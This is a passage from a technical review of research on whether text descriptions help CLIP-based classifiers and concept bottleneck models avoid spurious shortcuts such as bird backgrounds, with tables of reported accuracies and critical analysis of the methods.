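| Text without species names | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| Short descriptors, Pham and colleagues | 5.9% |
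| Short descriptors, Baron and colleagues | 3.7% |
| Full sentences, Baron and colleagues | 15.1% |
| Ordinary descriptors, Lee and colleagues | 4.5% |
| Comparative descriptors, Lee and colleagues | 18.6% |

By this measure, comparative descriptors thus carried about four times as much usable information as ordinary ones. But they added only half a point on CUB when the class names were present, because the names already gave CLIP most of that information.

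Birds are also hard to classify from descriptions alone. Using a larger CLIP model and full sentences, Baron and colleagues classified 101 kinds of food with 65.0% accuracy without the names, compared with 78.7% for the names alone. Descriptions of a dish can mention ingredients, which CLIP can probably recognize by name, whereas descriptions of a bird mostly list colors and shapes.

Ma and colleagues proposed a less drastic test. They use the class name in only one sentence, such as "An image of apple pie", and add descriptors that omit it, such as "crispy brown crust". Averaging then cannot improve the estimate of the name, so any gain must come from the descriptors. Ordinary descriptors raised accuracy by less than one point on six of seven datasets and by 2.4 points on satellite images.

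The researchers then used labeled photos to pick five descriptors for each class that matched its photos better than photos of the classes most easily confused with it. This raised accuracy on CUB from 51.8% to 53.8% and on satellite images from 43.3% to 49.9%. They concluded that well-chosen descriptions help. But selecting text based on photos can find text that happens to separate two classes without describing either. When the candidates came from a random pool, accuracy on flowers was 66.1%, almost the same as the 66.4% with real descriptors and well above plain CLIP's 62.8%. On birds and satellite images, the random pool did clearly worse than the real descriptors, so the content of the descriptors mattered there.

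Pham and colleagues built a classifier, PEEB, that never receives species names. GPT-4 describes 12 parts of each bird, including the beak, crown, wings and tail. PEEB finds those parts in the photo, compares each one with its description, and adds up the 12 scores. It was right 64.3% of the time on CUB. When the researchers gave it the descriptions of random other species, accuracy fell to 0.9%.

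PEEB depends on its text, but it may be using each description as a name for the species. It was trained on about 290,000 bird photos paired with these descriptions, including other photos of the CUB species, so it could have learned which text goes with which species. Shuffling names would also reduce accuracy to guessing. Two further findings support this interpretation. When Pham and colleagues left all CUB species out of the training data, accuracy fell to 17.9%. When they checked the descriptions of 20 species by hand, an average of 45% of the descriptors were wrong, yet the classifier had worked well with text of this quality.

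The 17.9% figure is the better measure of how well PEEB can recognize a bird from a description alone. It is still far above guessing and above CLIP's accuracy with scientific names. Better descriptions could raise it, since revising some descriptors improved accuracy on the affected species by about 10 points.

### Descriptions given to multimodal language models

*Multimodal language models* take text and images together as input and answer in text. Unlike CLIP, they do not have to reduce a description and an image to one vector each before comparing them, so they might make better use of details.

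Baron and colleagues tested this with statements about parts of the CUB birds. Each question offered one statement that was supposed to be true, such as "a bird with red wings", and five variants with a different color, shape or size. CLIP chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. GPT-4-vision, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, scored 72% on color, 81% on shape and 74% on size. But the text-only version of GPT-4 had written the "true" statements from the species names, so GPT-4-vision may sometimes have recognized the species and recalled the same facts instead of checking the photo.

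Pham and colleagues gave the same model, which they call GPT-4V, a photo and GPT-4's part descriptions of all 200 CUB species, and asked it to choose one species. It was right 69.4% of the time, five percentage points more than PEEB. But the prompt also contained the species names, and a model that can already identify many birds by name could do well without using the descriptions, so the score alone does not show how much they helped. GPT-4V also dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable.

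Newer work has tested other kinds of prompts. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) had models choose from a list of ImageNet class names. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used questions about images with spurious correlations, and one of its prompts was an instruction to describe any spurious features and then answer without using them. This warning is general, so the model has to work out what the shortcut is and what the right answer should look like.

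The controls developed for CLIP would be easy to reuse. Researchers could test a model on images like those in Waterbirds, giving it the class names alone, the names with correct descriptions, or the names with descriptions swapped between classes. If the correct descriptions improved worst-group accuracy and the swapped ones did not, the gain would have to come from the content of the descriptions. Replacing the names with arbitrary labels such as "class A" would show whether the model can recognize a bird from its description alone, as the people in the butterfly experiment had to do.

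## Whether a named concept measures what its name says, from 2021

CLIP can ignore a description when the class name appears with it. A concept bottleneck model can have a similar problem, even though its label depends only on the scores of named concepts such as "black wings". It can classify well even when a score measures something other than the concept it is named after. Researchers began to test for this in 2021.

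### How a correct score can give away the class

Suppose a bottleneck model has only one concept, "black wings", and has to tell crows from blackbirds. Both have black wings, so a yes-or-no answer would not distinguish them. But the concept network can output any number between 0 and 1. If it gives crows 0.95 and blackbirds 0.85, every score correctly indicates black wings, and the concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor can still separate the species perfectly with a threshold of 0.9. The difference of 0.1 might come from the beak or the background, but someone inspecting the model would see only "black wings".

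This is leakage, and joint training encourages it. Lowering a blackbird's score from 0.95 to 0.85 raises its concept loss by 0.11 (using natural logarithms). Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 0.01 for birds, so this adds only 0.0011 to the total loss. Guessing between two species gives a label loss of 0.69. The leaked difference could bring that close to zero, a reduction about 600 times as large as the increase from the concept loss.

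Rounding every score to yes or no would prevent this, but a model with many concepts could still encode the class in a pattern of wrong answers.

Two papers raised these doubts as early as 2021. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) reports that Margeloiu and colleagues showed that learned concepts need not match their intended meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues traced leakage and the label predictor's reliance on it.

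One concept's score can also carry information about another concept. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* tests how often this leads a model to select meaningless concepts. For each real concept, the researchers added a meaningless one whose scores were a noisy copy of the real concept's scores. They let each model use about five concepts per class. Depending on the dataset, copies made up 35% to 78% of the concepts that a linear bottleneck selected, and 0% to 24% of those that the paper's own model, which combines the scores nonlinearly, selected.

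Linear bottlenecks also paired some classes with odd concepts from the original lists. On satellite photos, "streetlights and road signs" counted in favor of "sea and lake", and on small everyday photos, "horse's foot" counted in favor of "frog". When the researchers removed 13 clearly irrelevant concepts from the linear model for everyday photos, its accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.1%. The nonlinear model had only five such concepts, and removing them lowered its accuracy by about one point.

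### Covering the tail and asking for its color

A concept's score can also depend on the wrong part of the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether a concept's score depends only on the region the concept describes, such as the tail for "tail color". They call this property *locality*.

The researchers began with artificial pictures that showed a triangle or a square in each of several positions. The shape in one position gave no information about the others, so there was no shortcut to learn. A seven-layer network predicted every concept perfectly. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging changes outside a concept's own region, they could move its score, which ranged from 0 to 1, by more than 0.9 on average. This is a worst case, since they chose the changes to fool the network and did not limit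 their size. When they instead blacked out a shape in a picture with ordinary contents, the score for that shape moved by 0.50 and the scores for other shapes by 0.05.

The model did poorly even on this milder test with the bird photographs of CUB. Blacking out the part a concept describes changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for blacking out an unrelated part. In one photo, the model still predicted the color of a tail that the researchers had covered. The difference was larger on COCO's everyday scenes, where the two figures were 0.144 and 0.095.

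The result on CUB is less surprising given Koh and colleagues' majority vote, which gave every bird of a species the same tail-color label. A network can therefore predict that label by recognizing the species from the bird's head, without using the tail. Raman and colleagues argue more generally that when concepts are strongly correlated, a network can predict one of them well from the others alone. Heidemann and colleagues had already studied in 2023 how such correlations affect leakage.

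Raman and colleagues reduced the problem by training on more combinations of concepts, which made each concept's score vary less between images with the same value for that concept. Stopping training early, penalizing large weights and training on deliberately altered images did not solve the problem without lowering accuracy.

### Concepts from a language model, scores from CLIP

Labeling 112 attributes by hand is expensive, so researchers turned to text. In 2023, Oikarinen and colleagues published Label-free CBM, Yuksekgonul and colleagues published Post-hoc CBM, and Yang and colleagues published LaBo. All three can build a bottleneck without anyone labeling concepts in the images:

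1. A list of concepts comes from a language model or a database. Label-free CBM asks GPT-3 for the important features of each class, its broader category, and things often seen around it.
2. CLIP compares each image with the text of each concept. LaBo and Post-hoc CBM use the resulting scores directly, while Label-free CBM trains another network to reproduce them.
3. A linear classifier learns to predict the label from the scores.

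For image x and concept i, Post-hoc CBM computes this score:

g_i(x) = ⟨h(x), C_i⟩ / ‖C_i‖²

Here h(x) is CLIP's vector for the image, C_i is its vector for the concept's text, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product, which grows as the two vectors line up.

A shortcut can enter at either of the first two steps. Asking what is often seen around a duck can put "water" on the list. Even if every concept describes the bird, CLIP's association of webbed feet with lakes can affect the scores.

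Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, measured this second problem on Waterbirds. They used only the 112 bird attributes from CUB, none of which describes a background. They then trained another classifier to tell land from water from the concept scores alone. Its accuracy was 72.8% with scores from Post-hoc CBM and 53.0% with scores from a bottleneck trained on human labels, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the accuracy was 90.1%.

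CLIP's scores for bird parts therefore contained a lot of information about the background. CLIP's associations may be only part of the reason, because Post-hoc CBM used graded scores and the comparison model used yes-or-no concepts. Graded scores leave more room for leakage, as the crow example shows.

### Roman law as a description of animals

A linear classifier on top of linear concept scores has a further weakness, which Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the *linearity problem*. Write f(x) for the image's features, W_c for the matrix that turns them into concept scores, and W_f for the matrix that turns the scores into labels. The model then computes:

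W_f (W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c) f(x) = W f(x)

The two steps amount to a single linear classifier W on the image features. If the list of concepts is long and varied enough, training can produce almost any W, whatever the concepts are called.

Tapli and colleagues built linear concept bottlenecks from random strings of letters and from terms taken from an article on Roman law. Both were still more than 85% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 91.3% for a classifier trained directly on the image features. When the researchers added a simple nonlinear step to the concept network, accuracy was about 25 points lower with the random strings than with relevant concepts.

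This resembles the WaffleCLIP experiment, in which random words performed as well as real descriptors. High accuracy is not evidence that a linear bottleneck uses the meaning of its concepts. A nonlinear step makes the choice of words matter more, but Tapli and colleagues did not test whether it protects against a planted shortcut.

They also proposed a way to judge a list before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest-scoring concepts and calculate the entropy of their scores, which measures how evenly the scores are spread. An entropy of ln 100, or about 4.61, would mean that all 100 concepts fit equally well. On the ImageNet classes, entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for Roman law terms. On CUB, the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for the human-chosen bird attributes and 4.49 for Roman law terms. Apparently, the vision-language model gave few bird attributes a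 score well above the rest in any given photo.

### How accurate the concepts are

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, compared the concept scores of several bottlenecks with labels for the same images. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that takes both false alarms and missed cases into account, and averaged it over "present" and "absent". A model that called every concept absent would score just under 0.5. The label to predict was the species for CUB and the person's gender for CelebA:

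| Model | CUB concepts | CUB labels | CelebA concepts | CelebA labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human concept labels | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| LaBo | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.98 |

Label-free CBM named bird species almost as well as the bottleneck trained on human labels, although its concept scores were no better than answering "absent" every time. On CelebA, all three text-based models predicted the label slightly better than the human-label bottleneck but the concepts much worse. VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to find each concept in the image, predicted concepts far more accurately on birds but not on faces. LaBo's low score for bird species may be due more to this particular setup than to the method, since the LaBo paper reported 81% accuracy on CUB.

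The human labels for birds are imperfect because of the majority vote. But the gap was even larger on computer-generated pictures of colored shapes, where the labels are exact. There, Label-free CBM scored 0.57 on concepts and 0.96 on the final label, while the bottleneck trained on exact concept labels scored 0.99 on both. Some of the same researchers had reached a similar conclusion in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*. Debole and colleagues summarize that paper as finding that concepts learned from vision-language models can be much worse than those learned from experts.

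### Colored digits

Inaccurate concepts might do little harm while conditions stay the same. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) changed the conditions between training and testing. Their models had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. All the odd digits were green in training, but all the even digits were green in the test.

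An ordinary bottleneck connects every concept, including color, directly to the label. The researchers' *causal bottleneck* instead arranges the concepts in a graph that runs from causes to effects. They use an algorithm to find statistical links in the data, then a language model to check which make causal sense. The algorithm linked color with whether a digit was odd, and the language model correctly removed that link.

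On the shifted images, every model still relied on the color, including the causal one. The models differed only when the researchers corrected the concepts by hand. Supplying the right digit raised the causal bottleneck's accuracy to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model, while correcting the color had no effect.

The meaning of the words clearly helped here, but only in the step from concepts to label, where the language model had to use the fact that color does not make a number odd. The network that turned pixels into concepts had still learned the shortcut, and the 90% figure depends on a person identifying the digit in the image for the model.

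### Beds with cats and beds with dogs

Post-hoc CBM's creators had proposed a simple use for named concepts: if one of them is a shortcut, delete it. In June 2026, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models* tried this on MetaShift, a collection of everyday photos sorted by which objects appear together. In one test, most beds in the training photos came with cats, while the beds in the test photos came with dogs. CLIP provided the concept scores. The researchers set the contribution of "cat" to zero without retraining the models:

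| Model | Beds, before | Beds, after | All five classes, before | All five classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78% | 0% | 90.6% | 76.4% |
| Nonlinear | 87% | 82% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

The paper's conclusion that the linear model had relied entirely on the shortcut cannot be the whole explanation, because the model had recognized 78% of the test beds, which appeared with dogs. Its "cat" score may have responded to dogs or bedrooms as well. Deleting the concept may also have lowered the "bed" score on every photo by enough for another class to win.

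Deleting the named shortcut did not improve accuracy in general, either. Over six shifts of this kind, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.1% for the linear model and from 84.8% to 83.1% for the nonlinear model.

The linear model's results on Waterbirds are harder to explain. After the researchers deleted its background concepts, it reportedly got every bird on its usual background right and every other bird wrong. The paper calls this a trivial predictor, but a model that always gave the same answer would get every landbird right and every waterbird wrong, or the reverse. Only a model that classified every image by its background would produce the reported figures. Bird concepts that carry background information could produce some of this pattern but are unlikely to produce a perfect split, so the figures may contain an error.

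### Noise, blur and fog

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested three concept bottleneck models on images with ten kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and missing pixels. Two of the models, Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM, took their concepts from text. The third, DCBM, built its concepts from clusters of image crops. All three used the same CLIP image encoder.

With the most severe damage, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet images, depending on the model, and in 89% to 100% of CUB images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70–75% to 27–35%. CLIP's image vectors changed less, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to the vectors of the undamaged images. The new top concept could still be close in meaning to the old one, though, because the text-based models had 4,589 concepts for ImageNet.

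The researchers also trained a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that works directly on CLIP's image vectors without any concepts. These are the accuracies on undamaged images and on images with medium damage:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet, damaged | CUB | CUB, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
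| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 50.7% | 55.4% | 41.0% |

The probe beat every bottleneck in all four columns. On ImageNet, the probe lost 23.0 points with damage and each of the two text-based bottlenecks lost 22.3, so those bottlenecks were less accurate from the start but not more fragile. On CUB, the probe lost 22.3 points, Post-hoc CBM 26.9 and Label-free CBM 35.4. The experiment gives no evidence that named concepts made a classifier more robust, but it did not include a shortcut that the concepts could have counteracted.

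### Repairing the concept scores

Of the main attempts to make concept scores match their names, only Kim and colleagues' included a test on a planted shortcut. They used LLaVA, a multimodal language model, to label whether the object in each training image had each attribute. They then trained an ordinary bottleneck on these yes-or-no labels instead of CLIP's graded scores.

They also removed any concept that resembled a keyword strongly correlated with the class. To find these keywords, they had LLaVA describe each training image in a sentence and GPT-3 extract keywords from the descriptions, then calculated each keyword's correlation with the class and used a cutoff of 0.3. On Waterbirds, this removed background words such as "tree". But the rule does not distinguish shortcuts from real features, so it could also remove "webbed feet" if the descriptions mentioned them often enough.

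On Waterbirds, a bottleneck trained on LLaVA's labels for the 112 bird attributes reached 80.8% worst-group accuracy, and one trained on human labels reached 85.0%. Both are well above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network reached after long training. The result with human labels is close to the 86.0% they achieved by labeling every background, although the setups differ.

However, besides the meaning of the attributes, the human labels gave the model a lot of information about which of 200 species it was seeing, because they came from the species table. Sagawa and colleagues' network learned only "waterbird" or "landbird". Training a network on species names alone would show how much of the gain came from the finer labels.

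LLaVA's labels were often wrong. It found 92% of the attributes that the human labels listed as present, but only 21% of its "yes" answers agreed with those labels. LLaVA's labels must still have contained useful information about the birds, even if they did not reliably measure the attributes they named. LLaVA also confused objects with their surroundings, and tended to label an opener as wooden when it was lying on a wooden table. Kim and colleagues therefore added an optional step in which other vision models correct the labels.

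Debole and colleagues used a small number of human labels more directly. People labeled concepts in 340 training images, and a statistical model called a *Gaussian process* spread those labels to other images with similar vectors. The influence of a labeled image shrinks with distance:

K(a, b) = α² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²)

Here a and b are the vectors of two images, and the method fits the numbers α and ρ to the data. At a distance of ρ, the influence is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is about 1%.

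With CLIP's vectors, this raised the concept score on CUB to 0.82, compared with 0.48 for Label-free CBM and 0.79 for VLG-CBM. On CelebA it reached 0.69, while the best text-based model reached 0.58. It achieved these gains with little labeling. But two images can have similar vectors because they share a background, so the method could spread a bird's labels to other birds on the same background. Debole and colleagues did not report a test with a planted shortcut.

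Correct labels do not tell a model where to look, so Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, also trained on marked regions. Their model, EA-CBM, produces a map for each concept that shows how strongly each part of the image supports it. The concept's score is the average of its map. Training adds three losses to the usual ones:

- One matches the features inside a marked region with the right concept, for example the features of the beak with "beak".
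- Another raises the map's values inside the region and lowers them outside it.
- The last compares altered copies of the image. The concept's score should fall when the marked region disappears and stay about the same when a different region of similar size does.

The researchers drew a 90-by-90-pixel window around the point that contributed most to a concept's score and checked whether it touched the right region. On CUB, EA-CBM's window did so for 98.4% of concepts, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model. Over six datasets, the improvement ranged from 8.6 to 42.2 points. EA-CBM beat every earlier model on this measure even with concept labels and regions for only 5% of the training images. The test is lenient because the window covers about 16% of the image, but EA-CBM's lead was also large for small parts.

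When the researchers removed all three losses, the figure for CUB dropped from 98.4% to 17.8%, but species accuracy stayed at about 86% and the concept predictions were no worse. On ordinary photographs, then, looking in the right place barely affected accuracy. It could matter much more when the background changes, but the main experiments did not include a planted shortcut. In the closest test, covering the right region of a test image lowered a concept's score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, while covering other regions lowered it by at most 0.21.

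Zhang and colleagues measured how much each concept's score changed, on average, between clean and damaged versions of the training images. They dropped the concepts whose scores changed most, kept the remaining scores as they were, and retrained the final classifier. On images with medium damage, this raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy every time, so the gain came from the choice of concepts to remove.

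However, a concept's stability under noise doesn't reliably show whether it is a shortcut. In DCBM, the most stable concepts were large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the least stable were small, thin slivers. On Waterbirds, a large lake behind a duck could easily stay more stable under noise and blur than the duck's webbed feet, so this method might discard the feet and keep the lake, which is the shortcut.

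## Describing the shortcut instead of the class, from 2022

A list of bird features does not stop a model from using the background, such as a lake, to classify the bird. When Gowda and colleagues trained a network with class descriptions, it still misclassified about four in five waterbirds on land. Other researchers have tried text that names the part of the picture that matters, or the part to ignore. For example, "a photo of a bird" can help a model separate the bird from its surroundings, even though it doesn't describe how waterbirds differ from landbirds.

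### Guiding attention toward the bird

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used such phrases to train an ordinary ResNet-50 in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*. Their method, GALS, has three steps:

1. CLIP compares each training image with "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". A standard technique then estimates which regions raised the similarity, which gives a map A with values between 0 and 1.
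2. The network learns to label the birds as waterbirds or landbirds in the usual way.
3. An additional loss penalizes the network when pixels outside the highlighted region influence its answer.

For each image, the total loss is:

classification loss + λ Σ |∂y/∂x| (1 − A)

The sum runs over the pixels, ∂y/∂x measures how much the output y changes when pixel x changes, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If A is 0.9 on the bird and 0.1 on the lake, a lake pixel adds nine times as much to the penalty as a bird pixel with the same influence on y. CLIP is needed only during training.

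On the usual Waterbirds dataset, where 95% of the training backgrounds match the bird's habitat, GALS raised worst-group accuracy by 2.9 points over the next-best method, which only corrected for the unequal number of waterbirds and landbirds. When every training background matched, the gain was 15.2 points over the next-best method, a network that learns which image regions to emphasize without text.

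In that second version, the labels fit "waterbird or landbird" and "water or land" equally well. Petryk and colleagues used this to test whether the phrase mattered. They kept the training images and labels, replaced the bird phrases with ones like "a photo of a landscape", and graded the network on naming the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 7.3 points higher than the 72.9% that a network without guidance achieved. When bird and background disagree, the right answer for one task is wrong for the other, so a general benefit of the additional loss is unlikely to explain both gains. This is some of the best evidence that a text's meaning can decide which of two rules a network learns.

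The guidance was far from perfect, however. With fully matching backgrounds, the most influential point in an image lay on the bird for 59.3% of images with GALS and 46.5% with the next-best method. GALS also fails when CLIP highlights the wrong region, and it cannot help when the shortcut and the real feature occupy the same pixels, as a person's age and race do in a portrait.

*PARIC* (2025), a successor to GALS that makes the attention maps probabilistic, scored 96.8% overall when all the training backgrounds matched the birds, compared with 96.7% for GALS. The difference is tiny, and overall accuracy doesn't show how either method did on waterbirds over land.

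### Moving images to another background

GALS needs a person to name the object but not the shortcut. LADS, which Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains*, needs a description of both the training conditions and the new ones. It was designed for changes such as from photos to paintings, but it can also create examples of the missing combinations of birds and backgrounds. It works by changing CLIP's image vectors and doesn't generate pictures.

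For Waterbirds, the user supplies "a photo of a {} in the forest" and "a photo of a {} on the water", with the class name in the gap. CLIP first decides which background each training image has. A small network f then learns to move the image's vector toward the other background, by minimizing:

α L_DA + (1 − α) L_CC

The first loss, L_DA, is one minus the cosine similarity between the direction in which f moves the image vector and the direction from the text vector for the old background to the text vector for the new one. It is low when the two directions are similar. The second loss, L_CC, is low when CLIP still recognizes the class from the altered vector, and α balances the two losses. Finally, a linear classifier learns from the original and altered vectors together.

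In this experiment, all the training images had matching backgrounds. On test images with mismatched backgrounds, a linear classifier without the altered vectors reached 62.3% accuracy, and LADS reached 71.8%. These figures are averages over the two mismatched groups, so worst-group accuracy may be lower.

Dunlap and colleagues also tried other descriptions:

| Descriptions of the two backgrounds | Accuracy on mismatched images |
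|---|---|
| Forest and water | 71.8% |
| The same, in other words | 72.4% |
| "At disco" and "at Supreme Court" | 67.8% |
| Meaningless sentences | 56.2% |

Descriptions naming a disco and the Supreme Court, which have nothing to do with the birds, produced 5.5 of the 9.5 points gained. The place names themselves may have contributed less than that. With α set to zero, which removes the loss that uses the background descriptions, LADS scored 59.4% in one set of runs and 67.0% in another, and the second figure is almost the same as the disco result. The correct descriptions added about four more points, which is the part of the gain most likely to come from their meaning.

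Dunlap and colleagues advise against using LADS when CLIP is very poor at recognizing the classes or the conditions. In their example, with one collection of handwritten digits and another of digits from photographs of house numbers, CLIP correctly identified which collection a digit came from only about 20% of the time, and LADS did worse than CLIP did without any training. *LARE* (2024) describes another limit, that each prompt in LADS covers only one new condition, and proposes a method intended to create more varied vectors.

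### Naming the background first

A user can also name the background without training anything. An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *PerceptionCLIP*, have CLIP estimate the background z of image x and then choose the class y with that background in mind:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

The sum runs over the possible backgrounds. This might help if, for example, a waterbird stands in a forest. With the class names alone, CLIP gives "landbird" a similarity of 0.260 and "waterbird" 0.255, because "landbird" also fits the forest. Adding "on land" to both texts might raise the similarities to 0.270 for "landbird" and 0.273 for "waterbird", since both now fit the forest. With "on water", they might be 0.241 and 0.246. If CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, it gives land a probability of about 94% and waterbird a probability of 58%.

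The results depended heavily on the CLIP model and on the words used. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| CLIP model | Class name only | "On land" or "on water" | More background names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3% | 66.1% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 16.1% | 41.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.6% | 44.9% | 61.1% |

The simple pair of background names clearly helped only one model and made another worse. More specific names, such as "in forest", helped all four models but lowered ViT-B/32's average accuracy from 87.3% to 78.6%.

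An and colleagues tested whether the meaning of a description matters, using ImageNet photos they had altered in 13 ways, for example by turning them upside down or adding fog. Describing the change correctly raised accuracy by an average of 1.16 points. A wrong description raised it by 0.57 points and random characters by 0.64, so about half the gain did not depend on a correct description.

*RoboShot* removes the background from the image vector instead. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), who presented it in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, asked ChatGPT for spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds. Its answers might include "water background" and "land background". The difference between CLIP's vectors for these two phrases gives a direction v, and RoboShot subtracts the part of the image vector x that lies along it:

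x − (⟨x, v⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v

In a simplified version of the paper's example, an image consists of 0.7 parts "water" and 0.3 parts "landbird". Subtracting "water" leaves only "landbird". RoboShot then obtains the birds' true characteristics, such as a long or short beak, and strengthens the corresponding directions in the same way.

Adila and colleagues tested the two halves of the method separately, which allows a direct comparison between describing the shortcut and describing the class:

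| Change to the image vector | ViT-B/32, worst group | ViT-L/14, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 27.3% |
| Strengthen bird features | 30.2% | 29.8% |
| Remove the background | 50.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 54.4% | 45.2% |

Describing the shortcut helped much more than describing the birds, although the bird features helped substantially once the background was removed. The content of the answers also mattered, since worst-group accuracy with ViT-B/32 was 54.4% with ChatGPT's answers but only 32.4% to 39.9% with those of three weaker language models. ChatGPT's training text may have included descriptions of Waterbirds, which was already a well-known dataset. GPT-2's training text is older than the dataset, but its answers still raised worst-group accuracy from 27.9% to 39.9%.

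RoboShot did not help every model. With ALIGN, another vision-language model, worst-group accuracy fell from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%. Adding the backgrounds to the class names, as in "waterbird with land background", was even less reliable. It raised ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy to 43.5% but lowered ViT-L/14's to 10.4% and ALIGN's to 5.8%.

Results from different studies are also hard to compare. Before any intervention, ViT-B/32 had a worst-group accuracy of 27.9% in Adila and colleagues' tests and 47.3% in An and colleagues'. That gap is about as large as most of the gains, and differences in wording or image selection could explain it.

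### Letting people describe the mistake

In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) ask people to describe the pattern in a trained model's mistakes. A user sees images of one class, with those the model classified correctly on one side and those it got wrong on the other, and then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it."

CLIP measures how similar each image is to the user's phrase, and a threshold divides the images into those that match and those that don't. The user gets a score, from 0 for a useless phrase to 1 for a perfect one, for how well this division separates the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers, and can try other phrases. The system then divides the training images of that class in the same way and retrains the classifier's last layer to minimize the larger of the two groups' average losses. A classifier that relies on the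 background does badly on one of the groups, so retraining pushes it toward another rule.

The study had 26 participants, all native English speakers with some programming experience but not necessarily any knowledge of machine learning. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. For Waterbirds, many wrote phrases such as "forest", "trees" or "no water".

Lee, Lam and colleagues compared the results with two methods that use background labels instead of text. *Last-layer retraining* keeps the image features fixed and fits a new final layer to data in which birds and backgrounds are balanced. *Group reweighting* is Sagawa and colleagues' method of reducing the loss on the worst group. All the classifiers in this table use image features from the same CLIP ResNet-50:

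| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% |
| Clarify, the researchers' own phrases | 75.7% | 83.8% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 78.7% | 90.8% |
| Group reweighting | 81.3% | 88.1% |

The average participant improved worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points but lowered average accuracy by 11.9 points. The gain is somewhat optimistic because the researchers used each person's best phrase, chosen by worst-group accuracy, which requires the background labels Clarify is supposed to do without. The best participant did better than both label-based methods, but that was the highest result among 26 people.

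The methods with background labels clearly outperformed the average participant, but implementation can matter just as much. Last-layer retraining scored 78.7% here, while two versions of it in an earlier study scored 63.9% and 51.3%.

Text descriptions helped less with the larger ViT-L/14. Worst-group accuracy was 79.5% with ordinary training, 81.8% with Clarify using the researchers' phrases, 85.9% with last-layer retraining and 88.5% with group reweighting. Lee, Lam and colleagues also compare Clarify's 81.8% with RoboShot's 45.2%, but most of that difference comes from the class labels, which RoboShot does not use.

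The gain was much larger on CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.1% with ordinary training to 83.7% with the average participant's phrase. Correcting for the unequal numbers of blond and non-blond people alone, without any text, raised it to 65.8%.

Some successful phrases didn't describe the background. One participant's best phrase for Waterbirds was "red", and others were "seagulls". A test with random phrases would show how much of the gain comes from dividing the images, regardless of how they are divided.

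### When CLIP puts images in the wrong group

A correct phrase can still fail if CLIP does not recognize what the phrase describes. Suppose there are 1,000 training images of waterbirds, 950 on water and 50 on land. A user writes "forest", and CLIP puts every image whose similarity to that word is above 0.22 in the land group. If CLIP makes no mistakes and each group gets half the total weight, each land image counts 10 times and each water image about 0.53 times.

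Now suppose CLIP puts 10% of the land images and 10% of the water images in the wrong group. The land group then contains 45 images that really show land and 95 that show water, because there were many more water images to begin with. Each image in the land group now counts only 3.6 times, and images that really show land get 16% of the total weight instead of 50%.

Whether this is enough depends on the alternative to the shortcut. Compare a background rule, which is wrong on every waterbird on land, with a bird rule that looks only at the bird and is wrong on 10% of all images:

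| What training minimizes | Error of the background rule | Error of the bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all images | 5% | 10% |
| Equal weight for each group, no grouping errors | 50% | 10% |
| Equal weight for each group, 10% grouping errors | 16% | 10% |
| Error on the worse group, no grouping errors | 100% | 10% |
| Error on the worse group, 10% grouping errors | 32% | 10% |

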